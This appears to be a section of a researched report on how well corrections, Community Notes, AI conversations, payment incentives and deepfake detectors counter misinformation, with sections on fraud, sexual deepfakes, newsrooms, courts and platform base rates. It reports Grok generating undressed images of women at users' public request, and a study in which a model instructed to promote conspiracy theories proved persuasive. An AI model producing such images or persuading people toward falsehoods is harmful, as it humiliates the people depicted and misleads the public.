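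| Inoculation ads on YouTube | Roozenbeek and colleagues: field study, 22,632 answers | Technique recognition up about 5% | Not measured | Tested within 24 hours |
| Inoculation ads on Instagram | van der Linden and colleagues: field study without full randomisation, 806 answers | +21 points in recognising manipulation in one headline | Not measured | Similar gap after five months |
| Inoculation ads on Twitter | Roozenbeek and colleagues: two field studies, about 7.5% of accounts exposed | No reliable measure | No meaningful change | No effect to track |
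| Inoculation in a simulated feed | Wang and colleagues: four experiments, 3,832 people | No consistent improvement | −0.16 SD, only in the most artificial feed | Tested in the same session |
| Media literacy training | APA: review of trials | Mixed; longer courses more promising | 1.0% reduction from tip images in the Facebook experiment | Three weeks in two studies, then fading |
| Training to spot fakes | Studies from 2021 cited by Ternovski and colleagues | Some improvement in some contexts | Not reported | Not reported |

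## Do corrections, conversations and incentives work after people have seen a fake?

Many people see a convincing fake before anyone has checked it. A correction that reaches them later has to undo the impression they have formed, but it can tell them more than a label does, such as what really happened. Researchers have tested written corrections, notes attached to viral posts, conversations with AI models and cash rewards for being right.

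### What a correction should contain

Suppose a fake video shows a mayor announcing that the polls will close at noon. A platform could mark the announcement as false, post the true closing time, or do both. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) compared these three kinds of correction using non-political headlines laid out like social media posts. American participants rated the headlines' accuracy before and immediately after seeing the corrections, then again a week later in one experiment and a month later in the other.

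At first, the two corrections that repeated the false claim and marked it as false worked equally well, and both worked better than the true detail alone. After a week and after a month, the correction that marked the claim as false and also gave the true detail was clearly the best. By then, only marking the claim as false had lost much of its effect, and after a month it worked no better than the true detail alone. People had longer to look at the combined correction, which may explain part of its advantage.

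The researchers meant the bare mark to imitate a flagged post that nobody clicks on for more information. An "AI-generated" label gives people even less information. The true detail serves the same purpose as the replacement cause in the warehouse fire story. A detector can't supply that detail, so someone has to find out what really happened.

People also trust a correction more when it explains why a post is misleading. In an experiment by Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, cited in *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), people trusted notes with explanations more than simple flags. Most of the difference came from the explanation, and little from greater trust in ordinary users as fact-checkers. In *Trust the crowd*, an experiment on claims about homelessness, fact-checks from ordinary users reduced confidence in false claims as much as those from experts. But Martel and Rand's warning labels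 worked less well among people who distrusted fact-checkers, so the source still matters to some people.

### Correcting a misleading article written by AI

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it helps to discredit the source as well as the content. In the first experiment, 603 Americans read either an unrelated article or a one-sided case for trickle-down economics written by ChatGPT. They then rated statements, including one that tax cuts for companies and high earners would benefit everyone.

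Some participants saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer had no detectable effect. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and invent facts. The passage made them trust AI-generated information less in general, but the article influenced them about as much as before.

The second experiment, with 620 Americans, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. The passage about AI was longer, at 301 words. After the article, some participants also read a 77-word debunking. It said that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of trickle-down economics.

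If the groups were of equal size, the published test statistics imply that the passage alone removed about 30% of the misleading article's influence, the debunking alone about 43%, and the two together about 76%. The passage's effect could be due to chance. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, because the combined group did not differ significantly from people who had never read the article. But each group had only about 100 people, and the estimated remaining effect is roughly 0.2 SD.

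The researchers suggest that the passage did little on its own because readers didn't know enough economics to see which arguments were wrong. A warning that videos can be fake has the same weakness if viewers can't tell which ones are fake. The researchers chose trickle-down economics partly because few people in a pilot test had firm views on it, so the experiment can't show whether the combination would work on committed partisans.

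### How quickly corrected beliefs return

In Wahlheim and colleagues' experiments, belief in false headlines rose again after every kind of correction, though it stayed below belief in uncorrected ones. How much it rose depended largely on whether people remembered the correction. They continued to doubt a headline when they were certain at both tests that it had been corrected, but when they were no longer certain a month later, their belief returned to about its original level.

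The researchers could not randomly assign people to forget a correction, and those who forgot it may have doubted it from the start. Still, these headlines gave people little motive to forget, so false beliefs can return without such a motive. Reminding people of corrections could help, but the effect may also fade. Wahlheim and colleagues cite a study by Carey and colleagues in which repeated corrections reduced belief in COVID-19 falsehoods only temporarily.

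### Do corrections backfire?

A correction could backfire in two ways. Partisans might defend a threatened belief and end up holding it more firmly, as some conservatives seemed to do in the 2010 study about Iraqi weapons. Repeating a falsehood to correct it might also make it more familiar, and people tend to mistake familiar claims for true ones.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested whether correcting a claim that suits people's politics makes them believe it more. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, including polarised ones where theory predicted that corrections would backfire, and none did. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected false claims that Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion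 of him did not change. This counts against the idea that partisans can't accept unwelcome facts, but it also shows that accepting them may have little effect on partisans' political opinions.

Repeating a falsehood in a correction seems safe as long as the correction clearly marks it as false. None of the corrections Wahlheim and colleagues tested increased belief in the falsehood on average. Belief did rise in some cases where people didn't recognise that they had seen a correction, most consistently when the correction gave only the true detail. A fact-checker who avoids mentioning a fake for fear of spreading it may therefore make the correction easier to miss.

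### What happens when a note appears on a viral post

The best evidence on behaviour comes from Community Notes, the system X uses to correct misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes, other volunteers rate them, and a note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023, including 6,757 on which a community note appeared. They compared each of these 6,757 with a weighted mixture of posts that had spread in the same way until then but whose proposed notes never appeared. Over the 48 hours after a note appeared, it reduced new reposts by 46.1%, new likes by 44.1% and new views by 13.5%.

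Measured over the whole life of the posts, reposts fell by only 11.6%, because most of them had already happened. The average post would have had 2,234 reposts without a note, and the note prevented 259. If those 259 were 46.1% of the reposts still to come, the number still to come was

259 / 0.461 ≈ 562,

or about a quarter of the total. The other three-quarters came before the note.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a different method to study 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They estimate that notes reduced later reposts by 61.2% and total reposts by 14.9%. They attribute the drop to users' own choices because, they say, X's recommendation algorithm does not penalise posts with notes.

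The drop was almost the same for left-leaning and right-leaning reposters (62.5% and 62.6%), and people who had seen a lot of misinformation responded as much as those who had seen little. Notes had less effect on people who had interacted with the post's author before (58.6%, against 68.2% for others) and on political posts. Slaughter and colleagues had expected notes to work worse on right-leaning posts, but reposts of these fell more (55.1%, against 41.8% for left-leaning posts). People mostly repost political content that suits them, so these results are hard to reconcile with the strong thesis.

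A person who doesn't repost a flagged clip may still believe it. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that some users may only become less willing to show support in public. Notes also seem to affect what happens to a post more than how its author behaves later. Chuai and colleagues found that a displayed note raised the odds that the author deleted the post by 94.3%. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 29,049 corrected posts with similar posts whose notes never appeared, and found no clear sign that corrected users made fewer misleading posts afterwards.

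### Notes arrive late or not at all

The median note in Chuai and colleagues' data appeared 18.1 hours after the post. Posts that received notes had typically collected half the reposts they would get in their first 36 hours within about six hours. The researchers estimate that notes would have reduced total reposts by 52.3% instead of 14.9% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

On X, someone usually disputes a misleading post long before a Community Note appears. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) reports that 99.3% of posts that later received a note had at least one fact-checking reply within two hours. Platforms can't treat such a reply as proof that a post is misleading, though, because 79% of a comparison sample of posts for which nobody had proposed a note also had one within two hours.

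Most proposed notes never appear at all. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed X's complete public records up to March 2025. Only 12% of the notes calling a post misleading were ever displayed. Raters jointly rejected 3%, and the other 85% never received enough favourable ratings from people with different views to settle the matter. Even when at least five users had asked for a note on a post, only 17.1% of such posts ended up with one. If each of those notes cut total reposts by 14.9%, and posts with and without notes were equally popular, the reduction across all these posts would be

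0.171 × 14.9% ≈ 2.5%.

Coverage by community notes was still poor in the autumn of 2026. NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online, found that X's notes missed the vast majority of the false claims it examined about the American midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Meta has replaced its American fact-checking programme with a similar system. Mantzarlis found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked (*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026). After the midterms, he reported that some of Meta's notes did not check facts (*Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*).

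### Why partisan fakes are the hardest to correct

X's agreement rule exists because a simple majority vote would let whichever side had more raters decide. Contributors mostly choose to check posts by their political opponents, according to research by Allen, Martel and Rand cited in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, although the notes they write are generally accurate. The system therefore tries to separate how helpful a note is from how well it suits one side. As Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explain, it converts ratings into numbers from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful) and fits them to a formula:

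predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (note's leaning × rater's leaning).

The system infers every term on the right-hand side of the formula from the pattern of ratings, without labels for which raters are left-leaning or right-leaning. In an invented example, the baseline is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of zero, left-leaning raters have a leaning of −1 and right-leaning raters have a leaning of +1. Both groups give a note about a cryptocurrency scam an average rating of 0.8. The formula fits these ratings if the note has a leaning of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.6.

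Another note correctly exposes a fake video that flatters the left. Every right-leaning rater gives it 1 and every left-leaning rater gives it 0. Now the formula fits if the note has a leaning of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.3:

0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the right, and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the left.

When Chuai and colleagues collected their data, a note needed a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to appear. The scam note would appear, but the note about the video would not, even if 90 of its 100 raters were on the right and it had 90% approval.

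X displays Community Notes about elections less often than notes in general. Around the 2024 presidential election, it displayed 6.9% of American notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of all American notes in the same period, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found smaller gaps in Britain, France and Germany. X displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a false rumour that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Users wrote fifty notes to correct it, but X displayed none of them because raters couldn't agree.

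Partisan raters can therefore keep a correction from everyone, including people it would have persuaded. Bias can weaken detection in this way even if no viewer rejects a verdict. This filtering also limits what the figures on reposts can show. Notes that appear have already won approval from both sides, so it is less surprising that left-leaning and right-leaning users respond to them equally. Nobody knows how users would have responded to the notes that the rule held back.

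Notes about AI-made media may work better than most. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) draws on more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts involving misleading images and video. Users took longer to report AI-generated media than other kinds, but raters agreed more once someone had identified it. Raters may agree more because whether software made a picture is a narrower question than whether a politician's claim is misleading. Slaughter and colleagues found some of the largest drops in reposts when the note's writer had flagged the media as altered, though they warn that other differences between the posts could explain this.

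X now lets AI systems write notes, while people continue to rate them. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI-written notes were displayed between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human-written ones. On political topics, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. The AI writers may have chosen easier posts. They flagged manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, three times as often as people did. AI-written notes waited a median of 6.0 hours for a verdict and human-written ones 6.3 hours, so faster writing hasn't removed the delay caused by rating.

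### Conversations that answer a believer's own reasons

Notes and fact-checks give everyone the same answer, even though people believe a claim for different reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers instructed to argue against the theory, starting from that evidence. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

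The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief also fell among people who had held it strongly. Conspiracy theories are a hard test because believers often have an answer ready for any contrary evidence, and may value the belief as part of who they are. If motives made people immune to facts, these participants should have been among the least likely to change their minds.

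A 20% reduction is a large effect for a short conversation, but most believers would still believe the theory. Someone who was 80% confident would end up at 64%, and would still think the theory more likely true than false.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin and colleagues found that conversations with an AI also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on a reputation for machine neutrality. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that a model instructed to promote a conspiracy theory can also be persuasive. The method therefore reduces false beliefs only if whoever runs the model wants it to and the model has its facts right.

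A model can draw on decades of published rebuttals to conspiracy theories about the Moon landings or the 11 September attacks, but there are none for a video that appeared an hour ago. Without a reliable verdict on that video, a model could explain why it looks suspicious, but it might also talk someone out of believing genuine footage. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study and read the replies, which many people who share a fake online would not do.

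### Paying people to be right

Paying people can show how much of a partisan gap closes when they have a reason to be accurate. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Rathje, Roozenbeek, Van Bavel and van der Linden asked 3,364 Americans in four experiments to judge true and false political headlines, and offered some of them up to a dollar for correct answers. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%. When the researchers instead paid people to identify headlines their political allies would like, accuracy fell.

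The 30% may include both people who had been answering to support their side and people who had not been thinking hard, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. The other 70% may reflect sincere differences in what people know, or a bias that a dollar can't overcome. Thaler also paid his participants for accuracy, and they still favoured messages they wanted to hear.

Payment worked mainly by making people more willing to accept true headlines that favoured the other party, and did much less to reduce belief in false ones. Similar payments could help with authentic footage that partisans would rather call fake, but they are less promising for deepfakes. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* reports that payment does little when the false claim is new to people. A reward can't give them knowledge they don't have, and a freshly made deepfake is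 new to everyone.

Platforms can stop paying people who spread fakes, even though they can't pay every viewer for good judgement. In March 2026, during the Iran war, X announced that creators who posted AI-generated war footage without disclosing it would lose their share of advertising revenue, permanently if they did it again. According to 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026), X said it would find such posts through Community Notes or through metadata and other signals from AI tools. Indicator's *X and Trump admin decide fact checking is good actually* counted 11 posts with displayed notes about AI-made media of the war, which together had more than 36 million views. X can apply the penalty without changing what a creator believes, but only if someone catches the fake.

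### Which of these measures need detection?

The table compares the main results. Researchers have measured belief far more often than attitudes or behaviour.

| Measure | Effect on belief | Effect on attitudes | Effect on behaviour | Must someone first establish that the item is false or fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled correction with the true detail (Wahlheim and colleagues) | Lower belief after a month, though part of the drop had faded | Not measured | Not measured | Yes |
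| General passage about AI's errors (Spearing and colleagues) | No significant drop in the article's influence | Less trust in AI-generated information | Not measured | No |
| The same passage plus a debunking (Spearing and colleagues) | About 76% of the article's influence removed | Less trust in AI-generated information | Not measured | Yes |
| Fact-checks of Trump (Nyhan and colleagues) | More accurate beliefs, even among supporters | No change in opinion of Trump | Not measured | Yes |
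| Community Notes (Slaughter and colleagues; Chuai and colleagues) | Not measured directly | Not measured | 46% to 61% fewer later reposts; 12% to 15% fewer in total | Yes |
| Conversation with an AI model (Costello and colleagues) | About 20% lower after two months | Not the main outcome | Intentions only | Yes, or the model may argue against something true |
| Payment for accuracy (Rathje and colleagues) | Partisan bias about 30% smaller | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, to decide which answers earn money |

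Opinions about people are the hardest to change. The fact-checks of Trump didn't shift opinions of him, and the fact-check of the fake Pelosi speech didn't shift opinions of her. When a deepfake smears a politician, an accurate correction may do more to stop the video spreading than to restore the politician's reputation.

Accuracy prompts and lessons about manipulation can work without anyone checking a particular clip, but almost everything that works after people have seen a fake depends on someone checking it first. A reporter might find the original recording, or a provenance record might show that an AI tool made the clip, so the check doesn't have to involve detection software. Debunking has to wait for that check, and when a note comes 18 hours after the post, most of the sharing is already over.

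## Where does detection reduce harm without persuading a biased audience?

Motivated belief weakens a detection result only when the person who has to act on it wants the fake to be real, and often that person doesn't. A woman who gets a call in her son's cloned voice, begging for money, wants to know whether it's really him. A moderator can take down a popular clip without convincing any of its viewers that it's fake. In these cases, the value of detection depends much more on its accuracy and speed than on anyone's politics.

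### What harm AI-made misinformation does

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation for Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*. People in the UK saw the items tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 items gave a substantively false picture and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They also judged that 46 items had substantive potential to cause specific harm in at least one of eight fields, including financial loss, damaged health, serious abuse and violent unrest, while the other 66 had little or none. So at least 48 of the 94 substantively false items had little or no potential to cause specific harm.

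Several of the eight fields involve politics, including unrest, climate policy, and social and political attitudes. Of the 58 possible outcomes that the researchers sorted by who would suffer them, 39 could affect a large part of society or all of it, ten a particular community, eight individuals in general (for example through scams), and one a specific person. About two-thirds of the possible outcomes were therefore broadly social or political, which weakens the view that detection matters mainly because of fraud.

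These figures don't measure damage. The 46 items include those that could cause harm as well as those that already had, and the 112 items are examples rather than a representative sample. Fact-checkers work mostly on public claims, so they probably see few scam calls or privately shared sexual images. Other evidence also suggests that much AI-made misinformation is fairly trivial. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) studied 91,452 misleading posts on X and found that the AI-generated ones centred on entertainment more often than the others.

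Sorting harms by who has to act gives a different picture from sorting them by topic.

| Harm | Who can act on a verdict | Does a biased audience have to accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation fraud | The target, a bank or an advertising platform | Usually not, but some victims want the offer or romance to be real |
| Sexual deepfakes | A platform or the police | No |
| Fake news footage or court evidence | An editor, judge or jury | No, though these people can have biases too |
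| Deceptive viral posts | A platform | No, if it removes the post or shows it to fewer people |
| Political persuasion | The voter | Yes, unless someone stops the item first |

### How accurate detectors are on current fakes

Detectors do much worse on recent fakes than their older test results suggest. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, tested twenty image detectors against ten generators. The best accuracy fell from 99.5% on generators released in 2022 to 76% on those from 2026. On the newest generators, most of the other detectors scored close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

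Results for video are worse. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) compressed 10,000 videos to imitate reposting on social media and tested 18 detectors on them. With each detector set to flag no more than 1% of real videos by mistake, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. The 225 volunteers who judged a small set of the clips did no better than someone who called every clip fake, and they mistook about one in three real clips for AI.

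One of the best detectors in Liu and colleagues' test became little better than chance after a video was re-encoded five times. *DF26* (2026) reports a similar drop for two other video detectors when they were tested on newer deepfakes. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, they scored 94.3 and 92.3 on an older set but 49.8 and 63.1 on a new one.

A forger who knows about detectors can do more damage. Hashmi and colleagues altered images in ways too subtle for people to notice, and all twenty detectors fell below 2% accuracy, mislabeling nearly every image, real or fake.

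Some commercial tools may be much better than the research detectors in these tests. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) describes a tool that caught a large share of AI-generated images from X in one dataset without flagging any genuine ones, though the tool's true false-alarm rate is probably above zero, according to the paper.

### Fraud

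*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) reports that in 2026 fraudsters used synthetic videos of the governor of the Bank of Italy to promote investment scams, and that American state attorneys general had flagged fake celebrity endorsements of cryptocurrency schemes.

People who see a synthetic video promoting an investment may badly want the offer to be genuine. Someone in a romance scam has even more reason to reject a warning, because accepting it means giving up a relationship as well as the money. Motivated belief is therefore an obstacle in both kinds of fraud, even though party loyalty plays no part. It is much less of a problem when a caller imitates a relative or an employer, since the target has good reason to check who is calling.

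A bank can delay a payment, and a platform can reject an advertisement, even if the victim still believes the fraudster. They may not need to analyse the video to do this. If the Bank of Italy confirms that its governor never promoted the investment, the platform knows enough to remove the advertisement. Someone who gets a suspicious call that seems to come from a relative can hang up and ring the relative on a known number.

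Detection software is most useful when such a check is impossible or nobody thinks to make it. But on a live call it has only seconds to analyze audio that is often compressed, and a false alarm could stop a genuine customer from reaching their money. A fraudster can also switch to text messages or hire a human actor, which leaves nothing synthetic to detect.

### Sexual deepfakes

Around the beginning of 2026, users of X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to undress women in photos the women had posted. They often did so in public replies, where anyone could see that the image was generated. The images humiliated the women anyway, so an "AI-generated" label would have prevented little of the harm.

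For intimate images published without consent, the useful response is removal, which often doesn't depend on whether AI made the image. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request, whether they are real or synthetic. A moderator needs to know who the picture shows and whether that person agreed to its publication. Even a perfect detector can't determine either, and finding that the picture is real wouldn't justify leaving it online.

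Software can still find sexual images before the victim does. It can also compute a digital fingerprint of an image that a platform has removed and use it to block new uploads. Cropping or editing the picture may defeat a simple fingerprint, and platforms can't readily search encrypted chats. An automatic filter might also do harm by taking down an ordinary beach photograph or a picture that someone chose to publish. Delay may be the most serious limit. If sexual deepfakes spread as fast as other misleading posts on X, a platform could meet the 48-hour deadline and still act after most of the damage was done.

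### Newsrooms

In September 2026 a picture circulated online that seemed to show the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reported that the image contained a SynthID watermark showing that it was made with OpenAI's tools. Readers who disliked Mahmood could still ignore the fact-check, but the watermark was enough for the fact-checkers to identify the image as AI-made, and it would be enough for an editor deciding whether to print it. Before the May 2026 elections, Full Fact was also using SynthID to check images shared by candidates.

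An editor can infer much less from a missing watermark than from one that is present. *Abductive Corroboration* reports that only 36 of 200 images from X made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had a SynthID watermark. None of the 120 images posted from 21 to 23 April 2026 had one, because OpenAI was still introducing it. Newer images should have it more often.

General-purpose chatbots are a poor fallback. In a trial, Full Fact asked several of them about false claims circulating online, and most said an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window was real. The charity counted 39 major errors in the trial's first five months.

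An editor also has to worry about rejecting genuine footage. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports how often each method it tests flags degraded but authentic photographs, because a false accusation from a detector can harm a real person. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) argues that people will trust a detector more as it improves, so the fakes it misses will be the most trusted and do the most damage.

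Hashmi and colleagues propose a tool that either certifies an image as authentic or leaves it undecided. It tries to recreate a suspect image with each of several known generators. If any of them can produce a close copy, the image is left undecided, since anyone with that generator could have made it. If all of them fail, the tool certifies the image as authentic. The researchers set the threshold so that the tool wrongly certifies at most 1% of generated images.

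This cautious method can certify far fewer images when it uses newer generators. Among 3,000 images from Reddit, a generator from 2022 could not recreate 1,116, or about 37%. Generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79, so a tool using one of them could certify less than 3% of the collection. The method also takes nearly 12 seconds per image for each generator, which is practical for a newsroom checking one important photograph but too slow for a platform checking every upload.

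### Courts

Judges and jurors can be biased too, but courts have rules about what counts as evidence, and a defendant can appeal. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man shown on video sexually abusing a sleeping woman. Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the police never found the device that recorded the video and could not establish the file's history. The defence argued that AI could have fabricated the video. But the woman recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the tattoo on the man's hand, and the defence offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this recording.

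Here the liar's dividend failed in front of people whose job is to weigh evidence. The court didn't need a detector because a witness could vouch for what the video showed. Footage of a stranger in an unfamiliar street might come with no such witness. Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* that lawyers in Canada expect courts to see more deepfakes and more claims that real evidence is fake.

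Tools for those harder cases aren't ready. Maura Grossman co-directs a Canadian team that is building a free detector for the justice system, in which several algorithms vote on whether AI made an item. Loriggio (2026) reports in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* that she has tried it twice on real cases, and both times the algorithms' results conflicted too much to be helpful. An inconclusive result is at least less dangerous to a defendant than a confident mistake. Prosecutors face the same difficulty when the alleged crime is making a deepfake. After a New Hampshire jury acquitted an influencer in the state's first such case, Sandle (2026) asked in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* how anyone can prove that content is AI-generated when it looks almost the same as the real thing.

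### Platforms and the problem of rare fakes

Platforms can reduce how many people see a fake by removing it, ranking it lower or withholding payment from whoever posted it. Meta removed a group of accounts that had posted AI-made political stories, citing its rules on harmful misinformation and inauthentic behaviour, according to Gadget Review's *How AI-Generated “Good News” Is Used To Manipulate Voters At Scale*. Many readers may have been happy to believe the heart-warming stories, but Meta could remove the accounts without persuading them. It acted after a report from Full Fact, so people rather than software had caught the accounts. X's threat to withhold revenue from creators who post undisclosed AI war footage also relies partly on people, through Community Notes.

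Platforms could act sooner if they checked every post with software instead of relying on notes. *The Synthetic Media Shift* found that the median time before anyone proposed a note on a misleading AI-generated video was 11.3 hours. But most posts are genuine, and when fakes are rare, even a small error rate on genuine posts can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose a platform scans 100,000 election posts, of which 1.4% contain AI-generated visuals. That is close to the rate that Kruschinski and Votta found in nearly 65,000 posts from the German and Dutch national elections of 2025, as endhitz notes in *Grok Chose Reform*. The platform therefore has 1,400 synthetic posts to find among 98,600 others. The best of Liu and colleagues' detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate caught 14.1% of fakes. It would correctly flag

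0.141 × 1,400 ≈ 197 posts

and wrongly flag

0.01 × 98,600 = 986.

Only 197 of the 1,183 flagged posts, or 17%, would really be synthetic, and the detector would have missed 1,203 others.

A detector that catches more fakes can make things worse if it also flags more real images. *The Synthetic Media Shift* compared six systems on about 21,700 images from X. The most accurate was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, which caught 55% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. The table compares it with another detector on 100,000 posts, first when fakes are rare and then when they make up half of the posts, assuming the detectors' error rates stay the same.

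| Detector | Share of posts that are synthetic | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 14.1%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.4% | 197 | 986 | 17% |
| Catches 55%, wrongly flags 15% | 1.4% | 770 | 14,790 | 5% |
| Catches 14.1%, wrongly flags 1% | 50% | 7,050 | 500 | 93% |
| Catches 55%, wrongly flags 15% | 50% | 27,500 | 7,500 | 79% |

If 1.4% of posts were synthetic, a platform that removed everything GPT-5-mini flagged would take down 19 genuine posts for every synthetic one. The model's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15% to about 0.8% for even half of its flags to be correct, assuming it still caught 55% of the synthetic posts. Some of those synthetic posts would also be harmless, such as an openly artificial campaign illustration.

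The same detector is far more useful on posts that people already have some reason to suspect. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. That may be too high for most platforms, and "fake" can include more than AI-generated content, but concentrating on popular posts seems sensible. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most viral misleading image posts as among misleading image posts in general. The equivalent ratio for videos was 1.25.

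The certainty a platform needs also depends on what it plans to do. If 17% of flags are correct, deleting flagged posts automatically would be reckless, but the platform could reasonably send them to a human reviewer. It might also stop recommending a flagged post until the reviewer has looked at it, which reduces an honest user's reach for a few hours. The platform needs much better evidence before taking away a creator's income.

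Detectors also need regular replacement. One detector in *The Synthetic Media Shift* caught 75% of the AI images posted in early 2023 but only 39% of those posted in late 2025. Its false alarms stayed fairly steady, so a platform that tracked only complaints from wrongly accused users might not notice the decline.

### Is political deception the case that matters?

Someone who thinks detection is irrelevant could reply that fraud and sexual images are a separate issue. Campaigners and politicians often justify detection tools by pointing to elections, and if the tools can't protect voters, helping a bank does little to support that case. Full Fact itself has pressed for stronger rules on political deepfakes. In a YouGov poll for the charity, 80% of people were concerned about political misinformation and only 3% found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine, according to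 Gulf Today's *ai deepfakes raise serious concerns for uk democracy* (2026).

The law does much less about political deepfakes than about sexual ones. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reports that under Britain's Online Safety Act, only sexualised deepfakes of politicians would probably be illegal. When a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK in October 2025, he reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who told him it did not meet the legal test for a crime. A politician can sue for defamation, but that is expensive and the culprit is often anonymous. The European Union's main rule requires professional users to disclose a deepfake, which still leaves viewers to decide how to interpret it. The law therefore tends to rely on informing the audience in politics, where motivated belief can do the most harm, and is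 firmest about sexual images, whose harm hardly depends on whether viewers believe them.

On that record, the critic is right that the political case for detection is weaker than its advocates imply. But when the British government rejected a ban on political deepfakes, the reason it gave was that there was no reliable way to tell what was real, not that voters were biased. If ministers meant that, better detection could change what the law can do, even if it never changed a partisan's mind.

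Their reason is also less decisive than it sounds. A ban could avoid the false alarms in the table by relying on complaints instead of software that scans every post. Freeman knew he had not defected, much as the woman in Iowa could identify her own bedroom, and his party and Reform UK could have confirmed that he had not. Investigators would need more evidence when a politician denied something only he could have witnessed, since guilty politicians can also call a real video fake.

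Some political fakes don't appeal to what their audience wants to believe. In October 2025, a fake video showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election, which she went on to win. The video could have kept her own supporters at home, and they had good reason to welcome the news that it was fake.
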